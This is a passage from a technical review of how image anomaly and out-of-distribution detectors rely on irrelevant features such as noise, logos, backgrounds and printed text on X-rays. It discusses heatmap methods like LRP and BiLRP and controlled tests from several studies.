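| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0% | 69.1 | 25.9% |
| Autoencoder | Grid | 74.6% | 66.4 | 8.2% |
| Autoencoder | Wood | 88.5% | 64.8 | 23.7% |
| Deep, VGG-16 | Toothbrush | 96.4% | 76.0 | 20.4% |
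| Deep, VGG-16 | Screw | 86.9% | 75.3 | 11.6% |
| Deep, VGG-16 | Zipper | 92.4% | 74.9 | 17.5% |

On MNIST-C, the highest scores were lower: 31.9 for KDE, 43.2 for the autoencoder and 59.7 for the deep detector.

Individual heatmaps show how the features that drive an anomaly score can differ from the actual defect. On wood, KDE responded mostly to the natural stripes and much less to the small holes that were the defect. For one bottle photographed from above, the autoencoder's heatmap highlighted fine details around the rim rather than the large contamination in the middle. For a zipper that had come open, the VGG-16 detector's score came mostly from the edge where the fabric met the white background.

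### Why each detector goes wrong in its own way

The 2020 study traces these mismatches to the structure of the detectors. For KDE, the argument starts from the fact that distances between random points become nearly equal in high-dimensional spaces. Write each squared distance as the average d̄ plus a small deviation. If γ times the deviation is small, each exponential in the soft minimum is nearly a straight line, and the soft minimum turns into an ordinary average of the distances. That average equals the squared distance to the mean training image plus a constant:

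o(x) ≈ ‖x − x̄‖² + constant

KDE then compares each image with a blurred average of all the normal images rather than with the most similar one. Every piece of wood differs from that average in its stripes, so the stripes dominate the score. This explanation holds only if γ is small enough. Distances that are nearly equal in relative terms can still differ by a large absolute amount, so with a large enough γ the soft minimum would still pick out the nearest image.

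An autoencoder fails when its reconstruction is far from all the normal data. The difference between image and reconstruction then has little to do with the anomaly. In the bottle example, the contamination was easier to reconstruct than some of the normal detail at the rim. The deep detector fails because its encoder distorts the geometry of the image. The encoder's weights, activation functions and pooling amplify some patterns and compress others, and a defect may lie in a compressed direction.

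Only the deep detector's problem carries over readily to PatchCore and its successors. PatchCore depends on what WideResNet-50 amplifies and compresses. It doesn't default to the average, because it looks for the single nearest entry in its bank, and it doesn't reconstruct anything. Testing the dependence on WideResNet-50 with the 2020 method would take an extra step. Kauffmann and colleagues derived the method's rule for carrying relevance from a distance into the encoder only for distances from the origin of the embedding space, whereas PatchCore measures distances from thousands of bank entries.

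### Why a poor match may not mean a shortcut

The Clever Hans score is a rough measure. It subtracts cosine similarity from AUROC, but the two are not on the same scale, since chance is 50% for AUROC but not for cosine similarity. KDE's third-highest score on MNIST-C was 31.0, for digits spattered with marks. Its AUROC there was 44.5%, worse than chance, so the score can hardly mean that KDE detected these anomalies for the wrong reasons. The score also rises automatically with detection performance. Averaged over the fifteen MVTec categories, the deep detector's AUROC was 88%, compared with about 63% for the other two detectors. To get the same Clever Hans score as they did, its heatmaps would have had to match the masks about 25 points better.

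A low match can also come from a heatmap that lies entirely inside the defect. If a detector responds evenly to a fraction q of the defect's area and to nothing else, the cosine similarity between its heatmap and the defect mask is √q. A detector that uses only the edge of a stain, covering 4% of its area, would score 20%, about the same as the toothbrush result, although it uses no irrelevant pixels. A heatmap spread evenly over the whole image would score 17% for a defect covering 3% of the image. A cosine similarity of about 20% can therefore come from a sound detector or from one that ignores the defect. The individual heatmaps are better evidence than the score, but they are selected examples.

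In *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) used LIME and SHAP, which treat a model as a black box, to explain the output of an anomaly detector. The detector is a variational autoencoder trained together with a second network that scores how real its images look. Their version of LIME divides the image into about 100 segments, swaps random sets of segments for their reconstructions, and measures how the error changes. A linear model then gives each segment a weight. SHAP divides the reconstruction error among parts of the image according to the average effect of adding each part.

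On MVTec images, the detector flagged 62 of 70 defective hazelnuts and 97 of 119 defective screws, with a threshold chosen on the same test images. Rashid and colleagues show four correctly flagged screws for which LIME and SHAP both gave the highest weights to areas without a defect. In one of them, both methods gave low weights to the damaged side of the thread. Rashid and colleagues found these cases by inspecting images by hand and don't report how often they occur.

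The explanation methods may have caused some of these mismatches. For a hazelnut with a small hole, LIME highlighted the border of the nut. When Rashid and colleagues redrew the segments so that one of them followed the hole exactly, the heatmap improved, although the detector was the same. LIME also explained the mean squared error over the image, whereas the detector flags an image by its largest single-pixel error. One pixel inside the defect can therefore trigger a flag even if most of the total error lies elsewhere. A good heatmap also doesn't guarantee a correct decision. Both methods located the crack in a hazelnut that the detector wrongly passed.

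### Splitting the score by frequency

A pixel heatmap shows where a score comes from but not what kind of pattern produced it. Background pixels might contribute because of a shadow, a stain or camera noise. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) introduced a way to tell such patterns apart for audio and heart signals. It adds one layer that converts the signal into frequencies and another that converts it back. The two layers cancel out, so the model's predictions stay the same, but LRP can stop between them and assign relevance to frequencies. This requires only one more backward step.

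Kauffmann and colleagues adapted the idea to images with the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a weighted sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies describe fine detail such as grain. Write v_k for the k-th wave pattern. The patterns are perpendicular and have length 1, so adding up the products v_k v_kᵀ gives the identity matrix, which can sit inside the squared distance without changing it. With δ for the difference between the test image and one training image, the contribution of pixel p at frequency k is

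c_pk = δ_p × v_kp × (v_k · δ)

Summing c_pk over frequencies gives δ_p², the squared difference at pixel p. Summing it over pixels gives (v_k · δ)², the strength of frequency k in the difference. The full rule scales these terms by R_j / d_j and sums them over the training images.

An image with two pixels has two wave patterns, one for their average and one for their contrast. If the test image differs from a training image by 3 in the first pixel and 1 in the second, the squared distance is 10, of which 8 comes from the average and 2 from the contrast.

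| | Low frequency (average) | High frequency (contrast) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Second pixel | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Individual entries can be negative even though the totals never are, so a heatmap for one frequency band needs more careful reading than an ordinary heatmap.

Kauffmann and colleagues computed ordinary and frequency-split heatmaps for D2Neighbors on the five MVTec categories where its F1 score was about 0.9 or higher: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. In the ordinary heatmaps, most of the anomaly score came from the defects, but a noticeable part came from the background. The frequency split showed that this background part came mainly from high frequencies, which highlighted the rim of the bottle, the lettering on the capsule, specks on the pill, the wood grain and the bristles of the toothbrush. The defects appeared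 mostly at middle frequencies.

They concluded from this that less noisy images would lower the scores, and a later test with a different image-shrinking method confirmed it. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) cites the result as an example of a finding that only a frequency explanation revealed. It also describes methods that use wavelets, which are short wave patterns confined to one part of the image. Wavelets show location and scale together more directly than cosine waves, which span the whole image.

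These LRP heatmaps, which show high-frequency contributions, explain only D2Neighbors, a pixel-distance detector. Kauffmann and colleagues tested PatchCore with the same change in how images are shrunk but produced no frequency heatmaps for it, so the evidence there is the change in its results. They suggest, as a possible explanation, that PatchCore's encoder responds strongly to toothbrush bristles and misses very thin bent ones once the image is smoother.

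### Explaining why two embeddings are similar

A detector built on a pretrained encoder also inherits the encoder's own preferences. If the encoder gives two images similar embeddings because both contain the same logo, any distance computed from those embeddings will reflect the logo too. BiLRP is a method for checking this. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, designed it to explain the dot product of two embeddings, a common measure of similarity. The dot product is directly related to the squared distance:

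‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² = ‖φ(x)‖² + ‖φ(x′)‖² − 2 φ(x) · φ(x′)

For embeddings of fixed length, a larger dot product therefore means a shorter distance.

A similarity depends on both images, so BiLRP assigns relevance to pairs of features, one from each image. This is easiest to see with an encoder that only multiplies the image by a matrix W. Writing W_i for its i-th column, the similarity is

y(x, x′) = Σ_i Σ_i′ (W_i · W_i′) x_i x′_i′

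Each term belongs to one pixel i in the first image and one pixel i′ in the second. It is large when both pixels have high values and the encoder maps them in the same direction. For a deep network, applying such a rule at every layer would mean keeping track of every pair of units. Eberle and colleagues proved that one can get the same result by running ordinary LRP separately for each coordinate m of the embedding and then combining the heatmaps:

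BiLRP(x, x′) = Σ_m LRP(φ_m, x) ⊗ LRP(φ_m, x′)

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every value in the first heatmap by every value in the second. Two images of 224 × 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs, so researchers merge pixels into patches and draw lines between the patch pairs that matter most.

To test BiLRP, Eberle and colleagues wrote a similarity rule by hand and trained a network to copy it exactly, so they knew the correct explanation. BiLRP recovered this explanation better than a simpler method based on second derivatives, which is impaired by noisy gradients in deep networks. They also proved that the contributions add up exactly to the similarity, but only for networks of rectifier units (which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero) without bias terms. Most trained encoders have bias terms, so the contributions may not add up exactly.

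### Printed text on chest X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to examine PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. The figures here come from the August 2024 preprint. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the study, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where the researchers work.

The dataset combined two collections of chest X-rays. One had 2,597 images without COVID-19, all taken at a single hospital years before the pandemic. The other, a public GitHub collection drawn from many sources, had 342 images with COVID-19 and 193 without. A linear classifier trained on the PubMedCLIP embeddings reached a class-balanced accuracy of 88.6%, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative images. It made no errors on the hospital's images. On the GitHub images, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it gave false positives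 for 40% of the patients without COVID-19.

BiLRP showed that pairs of COVID-19 images had similar embeddings largely because both images contained printed annotations. Ordinary LRP showed that the classifier also relied on annotations and treated marks in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID-19. The classifier often misclassified GitHub images without COVID-19 because their marks differed from those on the hospital's images.

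The 40% error rate comes from 10 errors on the only 25 GitHub images without COVID-19 in the test set, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 59%. All the positive images came from GitHub, so a classifier that recognised only the source would reach a balanced accuracy of 82% on this test set. It would also label every GitHub image positive. This classifier did not, so the embeddings must have carried some further information about the disease or about differences within the GitHub collection.

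This is a supervised classifier, and source and diagnosis were correlated in its training labels. The result shows that PubMedCLIP's embeddings represent printed text strongly enough for a classifier to use it. An anomaly detector trained on normal scans from one hospital would have no such labels, but unfamiliar lettering could still increase the distances it computes.

### Logos and people in everyday photographs

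Kauffmann and colleagues then compared three general ResNet-50 encoders, pretrained with CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, and a fourth ResNet-50 trained with labels. They trained simple classifiers on each encoder to distinguish among eight kinds of truck and among sixteen kinds of fish in ImageNet.

For two pictures of garbage trucks, BiLRP showed that CLIP's similarity rested partly on a text logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to the truck itself. To test the effect of the logo, the researchers pasted a similar one into every truck image in the test set. In pictures of fish, all three encoders responded to the people holding them, CLIP especially to faces and the other two to bodies. To test this effect, the researchers selected the test images that contained people and reweighted the classes so that a person's presence no longer predicted the species.

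| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The truck result is convincing because the logo hurt CLIP's performance and hardly affected the other encoders, as expected from the BiLRP analysis. CLIP also made the expected kind of error. Trucks wrongly classed as garbage trucks made up 55.1% of its mistakes on the altered images, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders.

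The fish result is weaker. Accuracy was lower on images with people than on the full test set, but it was also lower on images without people, even for the encoder trained with labels. Only Barlow Twins did clearly worse on images with people than on those without. The pattern of errors is better evidence, because in images with people, more than 70% of the mistakes with SimCLR and Barlow Twins were assignments to the six species that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4% for the encoder trained with labels.

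The researchers explain these preferences by each encoder's pretraining task. CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions. Printed text, a logo or a well-known face often narrows down which caption belongs to a picture, so representing these features strongly helps with matching. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to give similar embeddings to two copies of the same picture, made by cropping it at random and changing its colours. SimCLR also pushes the embeddings of different pictures apart, while Barlow Twins uses another mechanism to stop all embeddings from becoming the same.

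A person in the middle of a picture appears in most crops, so these encoders can match the two copies without representing the fish. A logo in the corner often falls outside the crop, which may be why they ignore it. This explanation fits the heatmaps, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, since CLIP was also trained on different pictures. Comparing encoders trained on the same pictures with different objectives would separate the effect of the objective from that of the pictures.

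None of these tests used an anomaly detector or the DINO encoders that many recent detectors rely on. The researchers also mapped the embeddings so that similar images lie close together. Trucks with an added logo formed separate clusters from trucks without one on CLIP's map, but not on the other encoders' maps. A distance-based detector using CLIP would therefore probably respond to an unexpected logo, which is an error if the logo is harmless and a correct detection if it is a misprint.

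### From a heatmap to a shortcut

A nuisance factor in a heatmap is not enough to establish a shortcut, because a shortcut also depends on the threshold. In the earlier factory example, the defective item could not reach the threshold of 20 without the nuisance part of its score. If the nuisance part were 10 and the defect part 22, the heatmap would still show a large irrelevant contribution, but the detector would catch the item from the defect part alone.

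Subtracting a nuisance factor's contribution from the anomaly score is exact when the score is the squared pixel distance to a single training image and the nuisance factor and the defect affect different pixels. With several neighbours, removing a pattern from the image can change which neighbour is nearest, and with a deep encoder it can also change how the network responds to the rest of the image. In these cases, the only reliable check is to alter the image and recompute the score.

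Pixel heatmaps also work badly for nuisance factors that affect the whole image. A dimmer lamp changes the pixels inside a scratch as well as those around it, so part of the lamp's effect looks like a response to the defect. A frequency split can help, because an even change in brightness affects only the lowest frequency. The split would help much less with a shadow whose edge is as sharp as a crack.

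Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that an explanation can serve as an evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They write mostly about language models, but they repeat an earlier criticism that applies here, namely that heatmaps often help researchers form an intuition without giving them a claim to test. The findings about CLIP's logo and D2Neighbors' high frequencies meet the standard better than most, because each led to a prediction about altered images that proved correct. The 2020 Clever Hans scores and the LIME and SHAP heatmaps had no such follow-up.

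*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau et al., 2024) shows how to get a testable claim about a shortcut without a heatmap. Its method, BEE, trains a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings, starting each class's weights at the embedding of the class name. It then searches for unrelated words whose embeddings lie close to the trained weights of one class but not to those of all the others. For fire trucks, one such word was "firemen". CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet correctly classified every image generated from a prompt for a peafowl. When the prompt also included firemen, it classified 5.3% of the images as peafowl and 93.4% as fire trucks. BEE needs a set of weights for each class, which a memory bank does not have, so it could not identify shortcuts in a detector like PatchCore without substantial changes.

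## Controlled tests that change one irrelevant property

A researcher can check whether a detector's decisions depend on an irrelevant property by changing only that property, leaving the fault as it is, and counting how many decisions change. The truck experiment used a pasted logo for this kind of test, but on supervised classifiers rather than anomaly detectors.

### What a controlled test can establish

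Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, describe each input as a pair (X_a, X_e). The first part determines whether the item is anomalous, and the second holds style features such as colour or background. The environment E, for example the hospital that produced a scan, influences only X_e. A researcher can change X_e directly, say by recolouring an image, or change E by collecting images somewhere else, which usually alters many style features at once. An embedding Z is invariant to direct changes of style if

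p(Z) under do(X_e = x) = p(Z) under do(X_e = x′), for all x and x′

The "do" marks a value that the researcher set, rather than one that happened to occur in the data. This matters because, in uncontrolled data, the dimmer pictures may also show more defects.

Their toy example has three numbers per item. Normal items satisfy 0 ≤ x₁ = x₂ ≤ 1, and x₃ is the environment, which is 0 throughout the training data. If an encoder keeps all three numbers, changing x₃ to 1 moves every normal item away from the training set. An encoder that keeps only x₁ and x₂ ignores the change and can still detect items where the two differ. An encoder that keeps only x₁ also ignores the change, but it gives the anomaly (1, 2, 1) the same embedding as the normal item (1, 1, 1). A detector can therefore pass this kind of test by ignoring nearly everything, so its stability means little unless it also detects anomalies.

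The type of error matters as well, since newly missed faults point to a shortcut, while false alarms alone show only sensitivity.

### Shrinking the same photographs in two ways

Kauffmann and colleagues changed only the software that shrinks MVTec AD photographs to 224 × 224 pixels. Their heatmaps had suggested that D2Neighbors, the pixel-distance detector, responded to high-frequency noise, and the change was meant to remove some of it.

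The detectors were built on images that the OpenCV library had shrunk by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies each pixel of the small image from one pixel of the large image and ignores the rest. The second condition used the Pillow library's bilinear method with antialiasing, which averages neighbouring pixels. If an image shrinks by a factor of five in each direction, the first method keeps one pixel in 25 with all its noise, while the second blends about 25 pixels into one. The second method is also the default in torchvision, a common image-processing library, so a factory could make the same change by accident when it updates its software.

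The table gives F1 scores from the 2024 preprint, first with nearest-neighbour shrinking and then with antialiasing. The last column is the plain average over the five categories. D2Neighbors appears three times because each row uses a different norm, which determines how pixel differences add up to a distance.

| Detector | Bottle | Capsule | Pill | Toothbrush | Wood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
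| D2Neighbors, ℓ1 norm | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.45 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.97 → 0.87 | 0.93 → 0.71 | 0.93 → 0.74 |
| D2Neighbors, ℓ2 norm | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.91 → 0.73 | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.85 | 0.93 → 0.67 | 0.92 → 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors, ℓ4 norm | 0.92 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.75 | 0.93 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.83 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.89 → 0.64 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.85 |

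For D2Neighbors with the usual ℓ2 norm, the false negative rate rose from 4% to 26%. Precision, roughly calculated from the average F1 and recall, fell only from 88% to 87%, so nearly all of the loss in F1 came from missed defects. This is good evidence of a shortcut, because the heatmaps had already suggested that the detector relied on high frequencies, and it missed more defects once those frequencies were removed.

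Choosing the five categories by D2Neighbors' original score probably exaggerates its later drop a little, because any high score is partly luck. The paper also reports no AUROC for the two conditions, so it is unclear how much of the loss a new threshold would have recovered.

The evidence about PatchCore is weaker than its average suggests. Toothbrushes account for about three quarters of its total drop in F1, and without them its average F1 falls only from 0.93 to 0.91. The preprint gives no false negative rate for PatchCore, so it is unclear from the F1 scores alone whether it missed more defects or raised more false alarms.

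For toothbrushes, the test also changed the fault slightly, because smoothing weakens the thin bent bristles as well as the noise. However, PatchCore recovered when the researchers blurred all the images before building it, a repair covered later, so smooth images still contain enough information to find the defects. The problem seems to be the mismatch between the test images and the ones PatchCore was built on, or how its encoder handles fine patterns.

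### Why cleaner images led to missed defects

In the earlier factory example, less noise pushed a defective item below the threshold. A calculation for the pixel-distance detector shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that each of the 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values in an image carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, on the study's scale from −1 to 1. The squared distance between a test image and a training image then includes the noise of both:

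noise part = 150,528 × (0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 753

Averaging 25 pixels divides the noise variance of the test image by 25. The stored training images are as noisy as before, so the noise part falls to about 391, roughly half its earlier value. If the images are otherwise identical, a defect that changes 1,500 colour values by 0.4 each contributes 240.

| Shrinking method for the test image | Sound item | Defective item |
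|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 753 | 993 |
| Antialiasing | 391 | 631 |

Any threshold between 753 and 993 perfectly separates defective items from sound ones in the noisy images. In the clean images, the defective item scores lower than a sound item did in the noisy images, so the detector passes it.

PatchCore scores an image by its most anomalous patch, so noise from the rest of the image doesn't add up in the score. This may be why PatchCore lost little performance on wood, where the high-frequency patterns cover the entire surface.

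### How the norm changes the effect

D2Neighbors can raise each pixel difference to the first, second or fourth power before summing. Higher powers favour a few large differences over many small ones. For example, take a defect of 100 pixels that each differ from the training image by 1, and 10,000 background pixels that each differ by 0.1:

| Norm | From the defect | From the background | Background's share |
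|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |
| ℓ2 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| ℓ4 | 100 | 1 | 1% |

The capsule results fit this pattern well. According to Kauffmann and colleagues, the fine roughness of the surface under the capsule adds high-frequency noise across the whole image, while the defects are small. F1 fell by 0.46 with the ℓ1 norm, 0.18 with ℓ2 and only 0.02 with ℓ4.

The ℓ4 version is described as generally the most resilient across all categories. It was the most resilient on average, but its advantage came from capsules and wood. It lost more than either of the other versions on bottles and toothbrushes, so no single norm was best for every product. Noise can include occasional large differences, such as one at a sharp edge, and a fourth power magnifies these far more than a square does. The choice of norm therefore changes which irrelevant patterns can dominate the score.

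### Harmless combinations the detector has never seen

A training set rarely includes every harmless combination of properties. *Red Panda* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) tests detectors on the missing combinations. It takes a dataset with several labelled attributes, treats one as a nuisance, uses the others to define anomalies, and withholds some combinations from training. For example, the training set might include a particular car model and left-facing cars, but no left-facing pictures of that model. Such a picture is a "pseudo-anomaly", which is harmless and should score no higher than a familiar image.

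The researchers did this with three datasets. In Cars3D, the nuisance is the camera angle. Five randomly chosen car models are the true anomalies, and the researchers withheld one other model for each of 24 angles. SmallNORB shows objects such as animals, trucks and planes. The nuisance is again the camera angle, and one object from each category is a true anomaly. Edges2Shoes contains photographs and line drawings of shoes, and the nuisance is which of the two an image is. Slippers are the true anomalies, and photographed sandals and drawn boots are the pseudo-anomalies.

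The method that they propose, also called Red PANDA, starts from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels and retrains it with the nuisance label of every training image. It doesn't need to know which attributes matter. The retraining combines several losses, of which the central one compares only images that share a nuisance value n:

L_con = log Σ exp(sim(f(x_i), f(x_j))), over pairs with n_i = n_j

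Here f(x) is the embedding and sim measures similarity. Lowering this loss pushes embeddings within each group apart until they spread evenly over a sphere. If photographs and drawings cover the same sphere evenly, an embedding's position can no longer be used to tell which group it came from.

Matching the distributions of photographs and drawings on the sphere doesn't ensure that a photographed boot matches a drawn one. Drawn boots could lie where photographed sandals do. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that matching the distributions is necessary but not sufficient, though they say the groups often line up in practice.

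A second loss keeps differently altered copies of an image close together. A third trains a generator network to rebuild the image from its embedding and its nuisance label. Since the generator receives the label separately, the embedding can drop that information but must keep everything else needed to rebuild the image. After retraining, the detector scores each image without the generator, using the distance from the image's embedding to the nearest normal embedding.

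The table reports three AUROCs for each dataset. The first compares true anomalies with all normal test images, including pseudo-anomalies. The second measures how often a pseudo-anomaly outscores a familiar image, so 50% is ideal. The third compares true anomalies with pseudo-anomalies alone. "Unchanged encoder" is DN2, a nearest-neighbour detector, and "adapted without labels" is MeanShifted, which fits the same pretrained network to the normal images without nuisance labels.

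| Dataset and method | True anomalies vs all normal | Pseudo-anomalies vs familiar (ideal 50%) | True vs pseudo-anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D, unchanged encoder | 94.6% | 56.4% | 91.6% |
| Cars3D, adapted without labels | 94.3% | 59.5% | 91.7% |
| Cars3D, Red PANDA | 98.5% | 50.6% | 98.0% |
| SmallNORB, unchanged encoder | 90.8% | 81.9% | 76.8% |
| SmallNORB, adapted without labels | 94.8% | 87.0% | 81.1% |
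| SmallNORB, Red PANDA | 95.3% | 58.1% | 94.3% |
| Edges2Shoes, unchanged encoder | 50.0% | 63.1% | 45.5% |
| Edges2Shoes, adapted without labels | 48.6% | 79.0% | 38.6% |
| Edges2Shoes, Red PANDA | 78.1% | 71.1% | 71.9% |

The clearest results for an ordinary pretrained encoder come from SmallNORB, where it detected true anomalies with an AUROC of 90.8% but scored a harmless object in an unfamiliar pose higher than one in a familiar pose 82% of the time. Any threshold low enough to catch most anomalies would also flag many of these harmless objects. Adaptation without labels made the pseudo-anomalies stand out more on all three datasets, probably because fitting the encoder closely to the normal images also fits it to their limited range of irrelevant properties, such as pose.

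Red PANDA nearly removed the effect on Cars3D and greatly reduced it on SmallNORB. On the shoes it detected far more true anomalies than the unchanged encoder but also gave pseudo-anomalies relatively higher scores, at 71.1% compared with 63.1%. The unchanged encoder's lower figure isn't much of an achievement, since that detector found slippers no better than chance. (The preprint's text says that Red PANDA still scored pseudo-anomalies above true anomalies on this dataset, but an AUROC of 71.9% means the reverse.)

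To check whether the grouping mattered, Cohen and colleagues also trained with one contrastive loss over all images instead of one per nuisance value. AUROC for true anomalies dropped to 78.0% on Cars3D and 80.5% on SmallNORB, which is worse than without retraining, so retraining alone doesn't explain the improvement.

These experiments measure false alarms, so they show that a detector is sensitive to a nuisance factor, but not that it found true anomalies because of their pose or drawing style. The images are 64 × 64 pixels, and the task is to detect unfamiliar kinds of object, which is much easier for an ImageNet encoder than detecting scratches. The method also needs labels for the nuisance factor, although these can be easy to obtain. For example, CLIP separated photographs of shoes from drawings with 99.97% accuracy.

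The researchers also comment on pretraining, but give no measurements. They say that encoders trained on ImageNet labels tend to emphasise the main object in the centre of the picture, and that their embeddings vary less with other attributes. For self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels, what is emphasised also depends on the image alterations used in training, such as SimCLR's random crops.

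### Tying a background to a class

Out-of-distribution detection is a related task in which a classifier should reject inputs that belong to none of its classes. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) introduced correlations of different strengths into the training data and measured how many of these inputs the classifier failed to reject.

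Their main dataset, Waterbirds, shows waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. The researchers varied the share r of waterbirds shown on water and used the same share for landbirds on land. At r = 0.5 the background carries no information about the type of bird, and at r = 0.9 guessing the type from the background is right 90% of the time. They trained a ResNet-18 on the labelled birds, then tested it on two groups of images from outside the training classes. The first group contained water and land scenes without either kind of bird, and the second contained unrelated images from three datasets, such as photographs of house numbers.

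The threshold was set so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images, and the test measured the share of outsiders it also accepted. This share is called FPR95, but it corresponds to the false negative rate of an anomaly detector.

| Share of birds on the matching background | Outsiders with a familiar background accepted | Unrelated outsiders accepted (average of three datasets) |
|---|---|---|
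| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

Empty scenes were always harder to reject, even when the background carried no information in training. The planted correlation made them harder still, but results varied widely across the four training runs behind each figure (standard deviation about 12 points), and did not change between correlations of 70% and 90%. The increase for unrelated images is clearer. In a simpler dataset of coloured handwritten digits, the share of images accepted from outside the training classes but with familiar colours rose steadily, from 5.4% without a correlation to 13.5% and then 30.5% as the correlation grew stronger.

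The classifier's mistakes suggest that it used the background. It labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. In CelebA portraits, where most people with grey hair were men, another classifier trained to recognise grey hair labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired.

### Which scoring methods did best

Ming and colleagues compared five ways to score inputs using the same trained networks. Three use the classifier's output: its highest class probability, a refinement called ODIN, and the energy score, which combines the raw outputs for all classes. The other two use internal features. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class in the embedding, and the Gram score detects unusual combinations of features. The table shows the share of outsiders accepted, with r = 0.7 for Waterbirds and about 0.8 for CelebA.

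| Score | Waterbirds: empty scenes | Waterbirds: unrelated images | CelebA: bald men | CelebA: unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 74.7% | 47.5% | 83.7% | 22.6% |
| ODIN | 77.3% | 34.1% | 81.1% | 11.5% |
| Energy | 74.2% | 37.4% | 71.3% | 13.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.4% | 0.8% | 78.8% | 2.3% |
| Gram | 58.3% | 0.7% | 81.2% | 3.1% |

Feature-based scores were far better at rejecting unrelated images. For outsiders that shared a familiar property, no method did well on both datasets. The Gram score accepted the fewest empty scenes but was among the worst at rejecting bald men, where the energy score did best. The comparison also uses only one strength of planted correlation per dataset, so it doesn't show which methods would deteriorate least as the correlation grows.

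Ming and colleagues also prove that some outsiders must fool a detector that relies on the classifier's confidence. Suppose the classifier has two classes and uses a direction p in the background features z_e as well as features of the birds themselves. For an outsider with no bird features, only the background remains:

P(class 1) = σ(2β × p·z_e + log(η / (1 − η)))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, η is the share of class 1 in the training data, and β measures how informative the background direction is. With equal classes and β = 1, a background value of 1.5 gives a confidence of 95% even though the picture contains no bird, and larger values bring the confidence arbitrarily close to 100%.

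Training in several environments doesn't necessarily prevent this. If there are no more environments than background features, and the environments' average backgrounds are linearly independent, there is always a direction p that is equally informative in every environment. A method that looks for stable predictors could therefore choose p.

Only part of this applies to memory-bank detectors. They have no class labels, so they cannot learn to associate water with the label "waterbird", and the theorem about confidence does not cover them. In Ming's experiments, the labels also shaped the embedding. A frozen encoder's embeddings do not depend on which training images the engineer collects, so a planted correlation can affect only the bank and the threshold. But familiar surroundings should still make anomalies harder to detect, at least for detectors that use one embedding per image. If every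 normal picture shows a bird on water, the embedding of a boat on water will usually be closer to the memory bank than that of a cat in a kitchen, because much of the picture matches.

### Planted backgrounds with frozen encoders

In *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*, Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2023) tested a detector closer to those discussed here. They cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto landscapes, then treated some object categories as normal and looked for the others. In training, they varied how strongly the normal objects correlated with particular landscapes, from a balanced set to 95%. In testing, they placed both normal and novel objects on landscapes that had not appeared in training. The detector compared frozen embeddings with their nearest normal neighbours and did not use object labels.

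The tests also used two collections with naturally occurring styles. One has satellite images of buildings, with Australia as the unseen region. The other, DomainNet, has pictures of objects in several media, with sketches and quick drawings as the unseen styles. The table gives AUROC for five encoders, using all features.

| Encoder | Pasted objects, 95% correlation | Satellite images | DomainNet |
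|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 78.9% | 61.9% | 51.1% |
| CLIP | 94.5% | 54.3% | 60.8% |
| ALIGN | 89.6% | 54.6% | 60.6% |
| BLIP-2 | 96.7% | 58.6% | 65.1% |

CLIP, ALIGN and BLIP-2, which were all trained on images with text, did much better with the pasted objects than the two ResNets trained on ImageNet. This advantage disappeared on satellite images, where every encoder was close to chance, so a good result with one planted nuisance factor is a poor predictor of results on other kinds of image. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the planted correlation, because a better encoder would probably recognise the objects more easily against any background.

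The distance measure also affected the results. Scaling every ResNet-18 embedding to the same length raised AUROC on the pasted objects from 79.8% to 86.2%, but lowered it on satellite images from 59.0% to 41.9%, which is worse than chance. Embedding length evidently carries irrelevant variation in the pasted-object data but useful information in the satellite images.

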